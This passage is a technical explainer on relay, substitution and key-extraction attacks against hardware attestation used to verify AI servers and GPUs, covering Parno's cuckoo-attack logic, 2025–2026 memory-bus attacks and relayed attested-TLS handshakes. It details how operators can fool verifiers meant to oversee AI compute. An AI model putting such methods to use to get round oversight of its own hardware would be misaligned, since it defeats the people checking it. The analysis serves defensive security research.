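# Relay and substitution attacks on hardware attestation, and what timing and physical defences achieve

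## How remote attestation works and how the wrong device can answer

Remote attestation lets a computer or chip show a distant party what it is and what software it has started. The distant party, called the Verifier, sends a challenge. The device returns a signed statement about its identity, firmware and software, and the Verifier checks the signature and compares the contents with what it expected. Cloud customers use attestation before they send confidential data to a rented machine, and a bank might use it before its systems transact with someone else's. The device and the operator who controls it together form the Prover. Attestation is worth doing only when the Verifier has some reason not to trust the operator's word.

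AI hardware is such a case. Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), in data centres that outsiders rarely enter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways for chip owners to report verifiably how much computation a training run used, which accelerators were working together and where the chips are. Location reports would let an owner show that chips under export control have not gone to a restricted buyer. All of these reports depend on the signing device being the one the report describes. In a relay attack, the operator instead passes the challenge to another genuine, properly configured device and returns its answer, which requires no leaked key or broken cipher.

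### One attestation, step by step

Before the first challenge, the device needs a secret signing key, and the Verifier needs a reason to believe signatures made with it. The manufacturer supplies both by putting the key into the chip and issuing a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its products. Only the holder of the secret key can make these signatures, which anyone with the public key can check.

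The device also has to keep an honest record of what it starts. It does so with hashes, short fingerprints of a file that change if a single bit of the file changes; engineers call such a fingerprint a measurement. In a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many ordinary computers, the measurements go into registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend them. Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial, give the rule as

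$H_{new} = H(H_{old} \,|\, m)$

where $m$ is the new measurement, $H$ is the hash function and the bar means that the two values stand end to end. The register starts at 0. After firmware $m_1$, bootloader $m_2$ and operating system kernel $m_3$, it holds $H(H(H(0|m_1)|m_2)|m_3)$. Each component measures the next one before launching it. A malicious kernel therefore arrives too late to hide: its own measurement is in the register before its first instruction runs, and no further extension will bring the register back to the value that a clean start would have left there.

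The exchange itself is short.

1. The Verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the device.
2. The device signs the nonce and its recorded measurements together. The result is the Evidence, which engineers also call a quote.
3. The device returns the quote along with its certificate.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, follows the chain of certificates up to a root certificate of the manufacturer that it already holds, and asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them.
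5. The Verifier compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurements with reference values, the known hashes of approved software.

The nonce stops the Prover from preparing answers ahead of time. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) uses a 128-bit nonce, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to collect a signed quote for each.

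A matching nonce shows only that the device signed the quote after the Verifier chose the nonce, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of remote attestation. The measurements inside the quote may date from a start-up weeks earlier, and the machine's state can change immediately after the signature. Asokan and Paverd list a related drawback: TPM attestation covers only the initial loading of software, so it misses an attack on a program already running.

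### The hardware that signs

A TPM holds a signing key and the registers described above. On request, it signs the Verifier's nonce together with the registers' current contents. Other components have to send it measurements of the machine, because it does not monitor the machine itself. Parno stresses in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* that the TPM specification requires the chip to withstand software attacks but gives no guarantee against someone with physical access to it.

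A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of the main processor. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which the processor blocks other software from chosen regions of memory and, in many designs, encrypts those regions, so that even the cloud provider's operating system cannot read them. The processor can then sign a statement about the code inside. In Intel's SGX, the protected region, called an enclave, belongs to a single application.

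A confidential VM extends the same protection to a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The main designs are Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA. The processor measures the virtual machine at launch and signs that measurement. The customer can install ordinary inference software inside without rewriting it.

Accelerators now have their own signing hardware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the attestation process on NVIDIA's H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. The chain from that certificate to NVIDIA's root has five certificates. The checking software uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a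 false one. The GPU's report lists 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, and the software compares them with values that NVIDIA publishes. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same exchange, which begins with a nonce sent to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote customer of a server with confidential computing receives the GPU's report together with a quote for the virtual machine.

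### Some genuine device signed

A TPM's certificate guarantees, in Parno's words, that the key belongs to "some TPM, not a specific TPM". Any Verifier that accepts every device with a valid certificate from the right manufacturer has the same weakness. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. If the company accepts any healthy laptop from a particular maker, it also lets in laptops it does not own. To keep those out, it needs to know which devices are its own, and it cannot learn this from the manufacturer's certificate alone.

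Attestation does not always identify the device that signed, and this is partly deliberate. If a TPM always signed with one key, any two websites could work out that they were dealing with the same person. The designers therefore gave each chip one endorsement key, which proves that the chip is real, and a practically unlimited supply of separate attestation keys for signing. Direct Anonymous Attestation goes further by showing the Verifier that a genuine TPM vouched for the signing key without revealing which TPM it was. On Android phones, Asokan and Paverd report, manufacturers loaded attestation keys in batches, with at least 10,000 devices sharing each key. These protections are sensible for a phone's owner, but they remove the information a Verifier needs to check whether one particular server signed.

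Suppose an operator has declared 64 inference servers at a site and promised that all of them run an approved software image that keeps no copies of users' prompts. The operator has altered one of them, server A, so that it writes every prompt to disk. Server B, in another building 300 km away, is the same hardware model and runs the approved image unaltered.

The Verifier sends a nonce to A. The software on A forwards it to B over an ordinary network connection, because A's own security hardware would sign the incriminating measurements. B signs the nonce along with B's measurements. The attacker doesn't need to break into B, because B answers such challenges in normal operation. A then returns B's quote and certificate to the Verifier unchanged.

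| Check | What the Verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Signature | Valid. B's hardware made it, and nobody altered the message afterwards. |
| Certificate chain | Valid up to the manufacturer's root. B is a genuine device. |
| Revocation | No entry. Nobody has ever extracted B's key. |
| Nonce | Identical to the one sent. B signed it a moment ago. |
| Measurements | Identical to the reference values. B runs the approved image. |

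The Verifier accepts A, and users send their prompts to A, but each line of the table is true of B. Longer keys or quantum-resistant signatures would not change any of those lines, because the operator forged nothing. *PRA-TLS* (2026), an attestation protocol, covers the same case, in which an attacker passes the request to another legitimate machine and presents that machine's valid evidence as the target's. When the borrowed answer comes from a TPM in another machine, this is usually called a cuckoo attack, a term from Parno.

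The operator could use one clean server, B, to answer for all 64. B would sign 64 different nonces, and every quote would pass. A Verifier that recorded the GPUs' identity certificates would notice the same GPU appearing 64 times. TPM attestation keys may not reveal this repetition, because B can sign under a new key each time.

### Where the idea comes from

Relay attacks are older than attestation hardware. In *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols*, Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2015) trace them to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl has to do well against a chess grandmaster in a game by post. She plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves into her letters to the other, so each grandmaster sees only strong moves from the address he is writing to. She finishes with either a win and a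 loss or two draws, without needing to understand chess.

Relay attacks entered cryptography in 1987. Adi Shamir had said that the Fiat–Shamir protocol, which lets a person prove her identity by showing that she knows a secret without revealing it, would remain secure after a million runs in a Mafia-owned store. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio objected that the store could pass a customer another verifier's questions and use her answers, without learning her secret, while she believed she was paying for her shopping. They named this mafia fraud. Most authors now use the term interchangeably with "relay attack", though some reserve "relay attack" for an attacker who forwards messages without changing them. Working attacks came much later, with contactless cards and keyless cars. Ordinary cryptography can't detect a relay because the relayed answers are genuine, so the standard countermeasure became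 distance bounding, which limits how far away a prover can be by timing its answers.

### Replay, relay, substitution and switching

Four kinds of cheating go by similar names, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

A replay attack sends the Verifier an old quote. For example, an operator saves a quote on Monday, while a server is running the approved image, installs a different image on Tuesday, and sends Monday's quote to the Verifier on Wednesday. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that nonces exist to stop this attack. They do stop it, because Monday's quote contains Monday's nonce and not the one the Verifier sent on Wednesday.

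In a relay, the answer is fresh but comes from another device, as with servers A and B. The nonce doesn't expose the relay, because B signs the right one. Moustafa and colleagues therefore require separately in their protocol that the result be fresh and that it belong to one particular device, since a protocol can satisfy the first requirement and fail the second. Sakurai describes a variant that needs no live forwarding. The attacker takes a genuine report from a machine in his possession and attaches a genuine certificate in which a trusted organisation vouches for one of its own machines. A Verifier that checks the two documents separately will accept both without detecting that they concern different computers.

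Substitution is a broader term than relay and covers any arrangement in which one device answers in place of the device that was declared or is doing the work. A relay is one way to do this, and physically swapping the hardware is another. For example, an operator could declare eight H100s by serial number, sell one of them abroad, and fit another H100 in the empty slot. The replacement answers the Verifier directly, from the correct rack and at the correct speed. A Verifier that checks only for an H100 with approved firmware will accept it.

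How much this matters depends on the rule the check supports. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose recognising GPUs by small rounding differences in their arithmetic. Those differences identify the model of GPU but not the individual card, and the researchers accept that an identical GPU could answer instead. That may be tolerable if the check is meant to show whether a certain class of hardware is busy. Export control, however, depends on which card is answering and where it is. Vendor attestation does not address location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes.

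In writing about AI services, "substitution" often refers to a different problem, in which a provider sells access to one model and secretly serves another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines that practice and rates TEEs as the most robust defence against it. A provider can swap the model without swapping the server, or the reverse. But attesting the model on one server protects a customer only if that server handles the customer's requests.

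In a switch-during-check attack, the quote is accurate. The declared device answers from the declared place with the approved software loaded, but only while the check lasts. Suppose the Verifier challenges a server every day at noon, and the operator starts the approved image at 11:50 and returns to a forbidden one at 12:10. The server complies for 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes, about 1.4 per cent, yet passes every check. Proof that the answer came from this particular machine would not expose the attack, because the right machine did answer. The attack relies on a predictable schedule, so Monfared and colleagues issue their challenges at random times, which prevents the operator from knowing when to have the declared set-up in place.

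## Stating what the check must prove and against which attacker

The altered server A passed because the Verifier's check could show only that some genuine server was running the approved image. A designer can avoid this mistake by writing down, before choosing a defence, exactly what the check must establish and who might try to make it pass when that claim is false. The answers determine which defences the Verifier has to pay for. A recorded key is no use against an attacker who has copied it, but where it would be enough, paying for guards and seals wastes money.

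### Four claims

The weakest useful claim is that some genuine device from the right manufacturer, running approved software, signed the nonce. A stronger claim is that a particular device signed it, such as number 17 of the 64 declared servers. For export control, the check must prove that this device is at a stated location. For a promise about how an AI service treats its users' prompts, the check must prove that the device that signed the nonce is also the one processing the prompts.

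The differences are clear when the check is used to count machines. Recording each server's identity key stops one clean server from answering for all 64, so the operator has to keep every one of them able to pass the check. But the operator can leave them idle while an undeclared 65th server handles the prompts. Knowing where the 64 are does not rule this out, since the 65th could be in the next rack.

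### Four attackers

A Dolev–Yao attacker can intercept, alter and invent messages on the network but does not hold the secret keys. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) treats resistance to this attacker as the ordinary requirement for a key-exchange protocol.

Malware on the host is better placed because it runs on the machine that the Verifier wants to check, between the network and the security chip, and can forward a challenge anywhere. It still cannot read the keys inside the chip or TEE if that hardware works as designed.

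An operator with physical custody controls the software and can also open the case, probe the circuits, and move or swap the hardware. Someone with a copied signing key can use any computer to sign a quote containing any measurements, even if they have never been near the device the key came from.

Confidential VMs are designed mainly to resist hostile host software. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP also encrypt memory against passive physical attacks, such as reading a memory module after removing it, but that Intel and AMD exclude active tampering with a running machine from their threat models. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings. A regulator checking an AI company's own data centre cannot make that assumption, because the company under suspicion controls access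 to the building.

### Parno's contradiction

Parno's small logical model, published in 2008, is the clearest account of why the wrong device can pass. Alice wants to type a secret into a computer, C. She has a trustworthy handheld device for checking it, and she can vouch that nobody has physically tampered with C. Malware on C forwards her challenge to a machine, M, in the attacker's possession, and M's security chip, $T_M$, answers. Parno describes the situation with seven predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a person, a computer or a chip.

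| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TrustedPerson(p) | The user trusts person p. |
| SaysSecure(p, c) | Person p says that computer c is physically secure. |
| PhysSecure(c) | Computer c is physically secure. |
| On(t, c) | TPM t is inside computer c. |
| CompSaysOn(c, t) | Computer c reports that TPM t is inside it. |
| TrustedT(t) | TPM t is trustworthy. |
| TrustedC(c) | Computer c is trustworthy. |

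Six axioms connect them, each holding for every person, chip and computer:

1. $\mathrm{TrustedPerson}(p) \wedge \mathrm{SaysSecure}(p,c) \rightarrow \mathrm{PhysSecure}(c)$. If a trusted person vouches for a computer's physical security, it is physically secure.
2. $\mathrm{On}(t,c) \wedge \neg \mathrm{PhysSecure}(c) \rightarrow \neg \mathrm{TrustedT}(t)$. A TPM inside a physically insecure computer is untrustworthy.
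3. $\mathrm{On}(t,c) \wedge \mathrm{PhysSecure}(c) \rightarrow \mathrm{TrustedT}(t)$. A TPM inside a physically secure computer is trustworthy.
4. $\mathrm{On}(t,c) \wedge \mathrm{TrustedT}(t) \rightarrow \mathrm{TrustedC}(c)$. A trustworthy TPM makes its computer trustworthy, because it can attest to the software.
5. $\mathrm{On}(t,c) \wedge \neg \mathrm{TrustedT}(t) \rightarrow \neg \mathrm{TrustedC}(c)$. An untrustworthy TPM makes its computer untrustworthy.
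6. $\mathrm{CompSaysOn}(c,t) \rightarrow \mathrm{On}(t,c)$. If a computer reports that a TPM is inside it, the TPM is inside it.

With five assumptions about Alice and the two machines, the derivation runs as follows.

| Line | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice trusts herself. | Assumption |
| 2 | Alice says that C is physically secure. | Assumption |
| 3 | C is physically secure. | Axiom 1, lines 1 and 2 |
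| 4 | C reports that $T_M$ is inside it. | Assumption (the malware's doing) |
| 5 | $T_M$ is inside C. | Axiom 6, line 4 |
| 6 | $T_M$ is trustworthy. | Axiom 3, lines 3 and 5 |
| 7 | C is trustworthy. | Axiom 4, lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | $T_M$ is inside M. | Assumption |
| 9 | M is not physically secure. | Assumption |
| 10 | $T_M$ is not trustworthy. | Axiom 2, lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | C is not trustworthy. | Axiom 5, lines 5 and 10 |

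Lines 7 and 11 contradict each other, but Alice would not notice, because lines 8 and 9 describe a machine she does not know about. She gets as far as line 7 and types in her secret.

The derivation goes wrong at line 5. By then it has placed the same chip inside two computers and attributed C's physical security, which Alice established honestly, to a chip the attacker holds. Axiom 6 allowed this by accepting the computer's claim about which TPM it contains, even though the computer's honesty was in question.

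Parno considers dropping an assumption instead. Alice can't assume that C has no malware, because that is what the check is meant to find out. She also can't simply drop Axiom 6, because she would then have no way to connect any chip with the computer in front of her. She needs better grounds for that connection, and Parno offers two.

One is a hardwired channel, a physical connection that leads to the local chip and that software cannot redirect:

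$\mathrm{HwSaysOn}(t,c) \rightarrow \mathrm{On}(t,c)$

The other is authentic knowledge of the chip's key from somebody Alice trusts:

$\mathrm{TrustedPerson}(p) \wedge \mathrm{PersonSaysOn}(p,t,c) \rightarrow \mathrm{On}(t,c)$

Parno thought a special port wired to the TPM was the strongest option, but unlikely to appear because the whole industry would have to agree on it. An ordinary USB or FireWire port will not work, because software on the machine controls the path from the port to the chip. Of the options manufacturers might realistically adopt, Parno preferred printing a short fingerprint of the TPM's key on the case for the user to enter into the handheld device. A third party could instead issue a certificate linking the chip to the machine, but would first have to find out which chip was inside. Cutting the network connection does not fix the problem, because malware that holds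 a copied key can answer locally.

Sethi and colleagues find the same problem in devices such as Bluetooth headsets. The user picks out a device by seeing or touching it, while the protocol uses keys and identifiers. Including the identifiers in the signed messages makes the two ends agree on who they are, but a compromised device can still relay the exchange to another device, and a user who doesn't know which identifier to expect won't notice the substitution. In a data centre, the Verifier therefore must not compile its list of keys by requesting them from the servers.

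In Parno's model, Alice could vouch for C because C was hers. A regulator who suspects the operator cannot vouch for server A in the same way, because A sits in the operator's building. Even if the regulator has repaired Axiom 6 and knows exactly which chip is in A, Axiom 2 makes that chip untrustworthy if A is not physically secure, and Axiom 5 then makes A untrustworthy too. Identifying the right device is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Axiom 2 is strict because it applies to every chip in hostile hands, however hard the chip is to break, so how much it matters depends on how hard that is in practice.

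### What the attacker gains by relaying

A customer who wants only confidentiality might not mind a relay. If the challenge is relayed to another genuine enclave running the approved code, the customer's data will go there encrypted, and that enclave should protect it just as well.

Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018) rejected this argument for Intel SGX in *ProximiTEE*, because redirection brings the data to hardware that the attacker can probe. In *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments*, Puddu (2023) works through the cases for an attacker who controls the target server's operating system, at least for a while, but cannot touch the server because it is in a guarded facility. This attacker also owns a second SGX machine and fully controls its software and hardware, but has not extracted keys from any processor.

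Relaying moves the victim's secrets from the guarded machine to the attacker's own. There the attacker can take as long as necessary to measure power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or sound, all of which can leak what a processor is computing. Hardening a program against these physical leaks is still an open problem. Relaying also helps an intruder who has taken over only the ordinary application that manages the enclave, and not the operating system. He can send the attestation to a machine where he controls both, as several known attacks on SGX require.

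A relay also lets an intruder exploit vulnerabilities discovered after they lose access to the intended server. Suppose an intruder relays an attestation on Monday, so the customer's secret goes to the intruder's machine. On Wednesday the data centre's staff find the malware on the intended server and remove it. On Friday somebody discovers a new way to read SGX enclaves. If the secret had gone to the intended server, the intruder would have lost access before the discovery. Because of the relay, the secret is still on the intruder's machine, where they can use the discovery to read it.

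A common answer is trust on first use, in which the Verifier accepts the first key it sees from a machine and only that key afterwards. Puddu objects that malware may already be present at the first contact. One SGX attestation mode lets a Verifier recognise a processor it has seen before, but this doesn't help if the first processor was the wrong one. Intel's attestation scheme for data centres gives each platform a unique identifier, but malware can submit the identifier of the attacker's platform during enrolment. Reinstalling the operating system just before enrolment would reduce the risk where possible, but it would require briefly trusting the operating system, which SGX is designed to avoid.

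Removing the anonymity features from attestation would not solve the problem either. The manufacturer certifies a processor's key at the factory, before anyone knows who will buy the processor or which server it will go into, so someone has to link the key to a particular server later. If the server's own software makes that link, Axiom 6 applies to the Verifier again. Dhar and colleagues propose a small trusted device, attached to the server, that times the enclave's answers.

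Puddu's analysis fits an intruder better than an operator who already has custody of every machine. A relay gives such an operator no new physical access, but it lets the operator choose which machine answers. If the Verifier accepts any genuine device, one server that has an unpatched flaw, or that the operator has already managed to open and probe, can answer for all the others.

### Physical custody can yield the signing key

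Three attacks in 2025 showed that physically breaking into server TEEs is cheap. All three need access to the connection between a server's processor and its memory.

*WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) broke SGX on Intel servers. *Battering RAM*, by researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted protected data from both Intel SGX and AMD SEV servers using a module that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack affects systems with DDR4, the older generation of server memory. Intel accepts that an attacker can use either method to target SGX attestation keys.

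In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They report that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully patched Intel machines that Intel's own service rated as fully trusted. With such a key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6.

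In the most telling result for AI hardware, Chuang and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's confidential computing by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They also ran a language-model front end that passed the check with no TEE protecting it. The GPU report was genuine, but a forged report for the virtual machine let them pass off the borrowed GPU as local.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, but not the keys with which the processor signs attestations. Sakurai explains that Intel's SGX and TDX, by contrast, hold the attestation key in main memory, where these attacks can reach it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret behind AMD's attestation keys from EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. Whoever has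 that secret can forge valid reports for any firmware version. An attacker therefore doesn't always need custody of a machine to copy its key, though Shen and Qin did need full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix the physical attacks. Intel regards WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail as outside the scope of its protection, and did not plan to give the first two a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail because AMD also considers it out of scope. The researchers who developed Battering RAM told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot patch it. Intel says an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 gives some protection against attacks like Battering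 RAM, but TEE.fail affects those same generations.

Manufacturers never promised that their attestation would withstand physical attacks by a machine's owner, so it is a mistake to use it to check up on that owner. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks making this mistake by admitting any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of where it was or who ran it. Proposals for AI can have the same gap. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of generative models, puts both memory-bus tampering and physically swapped GPUs out of scope. Intel advises those who rely on attestation to understand how well the platforms are physically protected, but a Verifier cannot learn this from a quote.

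A copied key is less useful if the Verifier knows which chips to expect. Sakurai's scheme compares the chip identifier in the Evidence with a list of an organisation's own machines. A key stolen from another machine fails the comparison even though its signatures are valid, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. But Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot get at the organisation's machines. If the organisation is itself the suspect, it can take keys from the chips on the list.

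Suppose the 64 declared servers have Intel processors of an affected generation. If the Verifier accepts any genuine device, one extracted key is enough to forge quotes for all of them. If it has recorded the 64 servers' identities, the operator needs a key from each server whose state it wants to hide. The extraction equipment costs under $1,000 and is presumably reusable, so extracting all 64 keys would cost less than $16 a server, plus labour. Recording identities therefore slows the fraud and gives inspectors more opened machines to find, but a company that owns 64 AI servers could still afford it.

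### Relayed attestation on Android phones

Attestation relays are already in use on phones. Android's Key Attestation lets an app's server request a signed statement from a phone's security hardware about how the phone started up. A bank, for example, can use this statement to reject phones with a modified operating system, but people who modify their phones still want to pass the check.

For years, users bypassed attestation with leaked keys. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) reports that the keys came from flaws in phones' security hardware or from manufacturers' carelessness, and that users shared them on forums. But once a key was public, its serial number could go on a revocation list, and everyone using that key had to find another.

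Some developers then turned to relaying. Software on the modified phone intercepts the request and sends the nonce and the app's details to a second phone elsewhere, which produces the signed answer. In one arrangement, the second phone uses a leaked key to sign for many other phones without revealing the key to them. In another, the second phone has a flaw in its start-up process, so its genuine security hardware attests that a modified system is intact.

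Revocation depends on finding leaked keys, but the operators of a relay keep their key to themselves, so nobody can find it on a forum and report it. If the app's server notices something odd and the key is revoked, the operators can replace the key or switch to another phone. If the relay uses genuine security hardware, no key has leaked, so there may be nothing to report until someone works out that one phone is answering for many.

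Android is gradually replacing long-lived factory keys with short-lived ones that phones obtain over the network. According to Guardsquare, this will stop relays that use leaked factory keys, but not those that exploit a start-up flaw. Guardsquare recommends looking for signs of sharing, such as one manufacturer's key appearing on another manufacturer's phone. The company sells protection for mobile apps and gives no figures for how common these relays are, but its account shows that hobbyists can build and share them.

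A Verifier of AI servers has an easier task in one respect than an app's server, which has to accept phones it has never seen before. The Verifier has a known inventory and can refuse every key not on it.

### Matching the defence to the claim and the attacker

Each cell of the table assumes a fresh nonce and a valid signature, and gives the defence that the check then depends on. An operator suspected of cheating belongs in the physical custody column, and also in the last column if keys have already been extracted from its type of hardware.

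| Claim | Someone on the network | Malware on the host | Operator with physical custody | Holder of a copied signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine device answered | The manufacturer's certificate | The same; a relay leaves this claim true | Chips that keep their keys under probing, or premises that someone else guards | Revocation, once somebody notices the copy |
| This particular device answered | A recorded identity key | An identity key that the Verifier got through a hardwired channel or from a trusted person | A recorded key, with seals and inspections to show that nobody has opened the device | A recorded key, if the copy came from another device; otherwise inspection, or a timed task that only the real hardware can finish |
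| It stands at this place | A recorded key and a trustworthy record of where the device is | The same, since malware cannot move a chip | Limits on round-trip time from known points, with inspections | Inspection on site, since a nearby computer with the copied key can answer in time |
| It is also doing the work | An encrypted connection tied to the Evidence | The same, with the connection's key inside the TEE | Timed challenges to the working hardware at unpredictable moments, and control of its network links | Timed challenges that need the declared hardware and data, since a copied key can vouch for a connection to any computer |

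## Binding the evidence to the encrypted connection

A server's quote alone does not show a customer that the machine that signed it will be the one to decrypt prompts sent over the network. The usual remedy is attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The customer's software, acting as the Verifier, accepts a connection only if the server has attested. In 2026, however, researchers showed that an attacker can relay the Evidence in several deployed versions. The weakness comes from the order in which the two ends of a TLS connection agree on keys and identify themselves.

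### How a TLS connection starts

TLS 1.3, the current version, begins with an exchange called the handshake.

1. The client sends a ClientHello message with a nonce and a public value $g^x$, which it computes from a secret number $x$.
2. The server answers with a ServerHello message containing its own public value $g^y$. Each side combines its secret number with the other's public value, which gives both of them the same shared secret $g^{xy}$. They encrypt everything from here on.
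3. The server sends its certificate, which contains a public key. It then signs the handshake so far with the matching private key, in a message called CertificateVerify, and closes its part with a Finished message.
4. The client checks all this, sends its own Finished message, and starts sending application data such as prompts.

The first two steps use Diffie–Hellman key exchange. A toy version uses powers of 5 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. A client with the secret number 6 sends $5^6$, which leaves 8. A server with the secret number 15 sends $5^{15}$, which leaves 19. The client raises 19 to the 6th power, the server raises 8 to the 15th, and both get 2. Real connections use numbers so large that an eavesdropper who sees both public values cannot work out the secret.

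After step 2 the client shares a secret with somebody, but it has no idea with whom. It finds out only in step 3.

### Before, during or after the handshake

In pre-handshake attestation, such as Intel's RA-TLS, the server produces its Evidence before any client connects and puts it in its certificate. The Evidence contains a hash of the server's public TLS key, so nobody can substitute another key without the client noticing. Ordinary TLS software can carry such a certificate, but Sardar (2025) points out that the Evidence is not fresh for each connection and does not cover the server's integrity while it runs.

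Intra-handshake attestation fixes the freshness problem. The client sends a nonce at the start of the handshake, and the server generates Evidence for that nonce in time to send it in step 3. This avoids an extra round trip. Sardar recommended intra-handshake attestation in 2024 as both fast and secure, but his later work overturned that advice.

In post-handshake attestation, the two sides complete an ordinary handshake and then exchange a nonce and Evidence inside the encrypted connection. This takes longer, but the client can repeat the check while the connection stays open.

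### Diversion attacks

Suppose a customer wants to reach declared server 17, which is in a guarded building. An attacker on the network redirects the connection to his own machine, which runs the same approved software in a TEE. The handshake succeeds and the Evidence is valid because the customer is connected to the machine that attested, even though that machine is the attacker's and not server 17.

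Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found this attack in Intel's RA-TLS and in TLS-a, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS standard. Both protocols replace the usual certificate, which identifies the server, with Evidence, which describes only the server's software and configuration. One compromised TEE anywhere could therefore undermine every such connection. The client can prevent this by checking the server's certified long-term identity as well as its Evidence.

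Sakurai considers diversion a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. A customer who trusts the organisation that owns the servers needs only a list of its chips to prevent such diversion.

### Relay attacks

In a relay attack on attested TLS, the client's connection ends at a machine that did not attest. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) looked for such attacks with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break it. In their model, the attacker controls the network. They started from a version of the protocol in which they had already repaired the diversion flaw, to see what flaws remained.

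They also let the attacker obtain the server's private TLS key. Software inside the confidential VM usually generates this key and keeps it in the VM's memory, whereas the key that signs Evidence belongs to the processor's attestation system. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft still being revised, lists several ways the TLS key could leak without physical access to the machine. Faulty code might expose it. An operator might copy a VM together with the state of its random number generator, so that two VMs produce the same key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could report success while returning numbers that were not random enough. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* adds physical access and side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing.

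The altered server A and the clean server B from the earlier example can now carry out the attack. B's Evidence covers the Verifier's nonce and B's public TLS key, and A has a copy of the matching private key. A uses the secret number 9 with the Verifier and 3 with B.

| Step | From and to | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifier to A | ClientHello with a nonce and the public value 8 |
| 2 | A to B | A separate ClientHello with the same nonce and the public value 10 |
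| 3 | B to A | The public value 19, and Evidence covering the nonce and B's public TLS key |
| 4 | A to Verifier | The public value 11, B's Evidence unchanged, and a signature over this handshake made with B's private TLS key |
| 5 | Verifier to A | Prompts, which A can decrypt |

The Verifier finds its own nonce in the Evidence, along with approved measurements and a public key that matches the signature on the handshake, so every check passes. But the Verifier and A share the secret 9, while A and B share the secret 5 on a separate connection. Nothing in the Evidence depends on either secret, so the Verifier can't tell that they differ. If the Evidence had covered only the nonce, A could have signed the handshake with its own private key instead of B's.

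### What the models proved

The property that failed can be written as a rule about a piece of Evidence $e$ and two keys:

$\mathrm{Client}(e,k) \wedge \mathrm{Server}(e,k') \rightarrow k = k'$

Whenever a client accepts $e$ on a connection with key $k$, and a server issued $e$ on a connection with key $k'$, $k$ must equal $k'$. In the example, $k$ is 9 and $k'$ is 5.

TLS derives several keys as the handshake proceeds, so Sardar and colleagues tested the rule at three levels. Level 1 concerns the shared secret $g^{xy}$. Level 2 concerns the client's handshake key, which depends on that secret and on the messages up to ServerHello. Level 3 concerns the key that encrypts the client's application data, which depends on everything up to the server's Finished message. A protocol that satisfies level 3 also satisfies the other two.

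| What the Evidence covers | Where it appeared | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, as first analysed | No | No | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | No known product | No | No | No |
| Early exporter | No known product | Yes | No | No |
| Server's public TLS key | No known product | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product | Yes | No | No |
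| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, and Meta's revised specification | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft | Yes | No | No |
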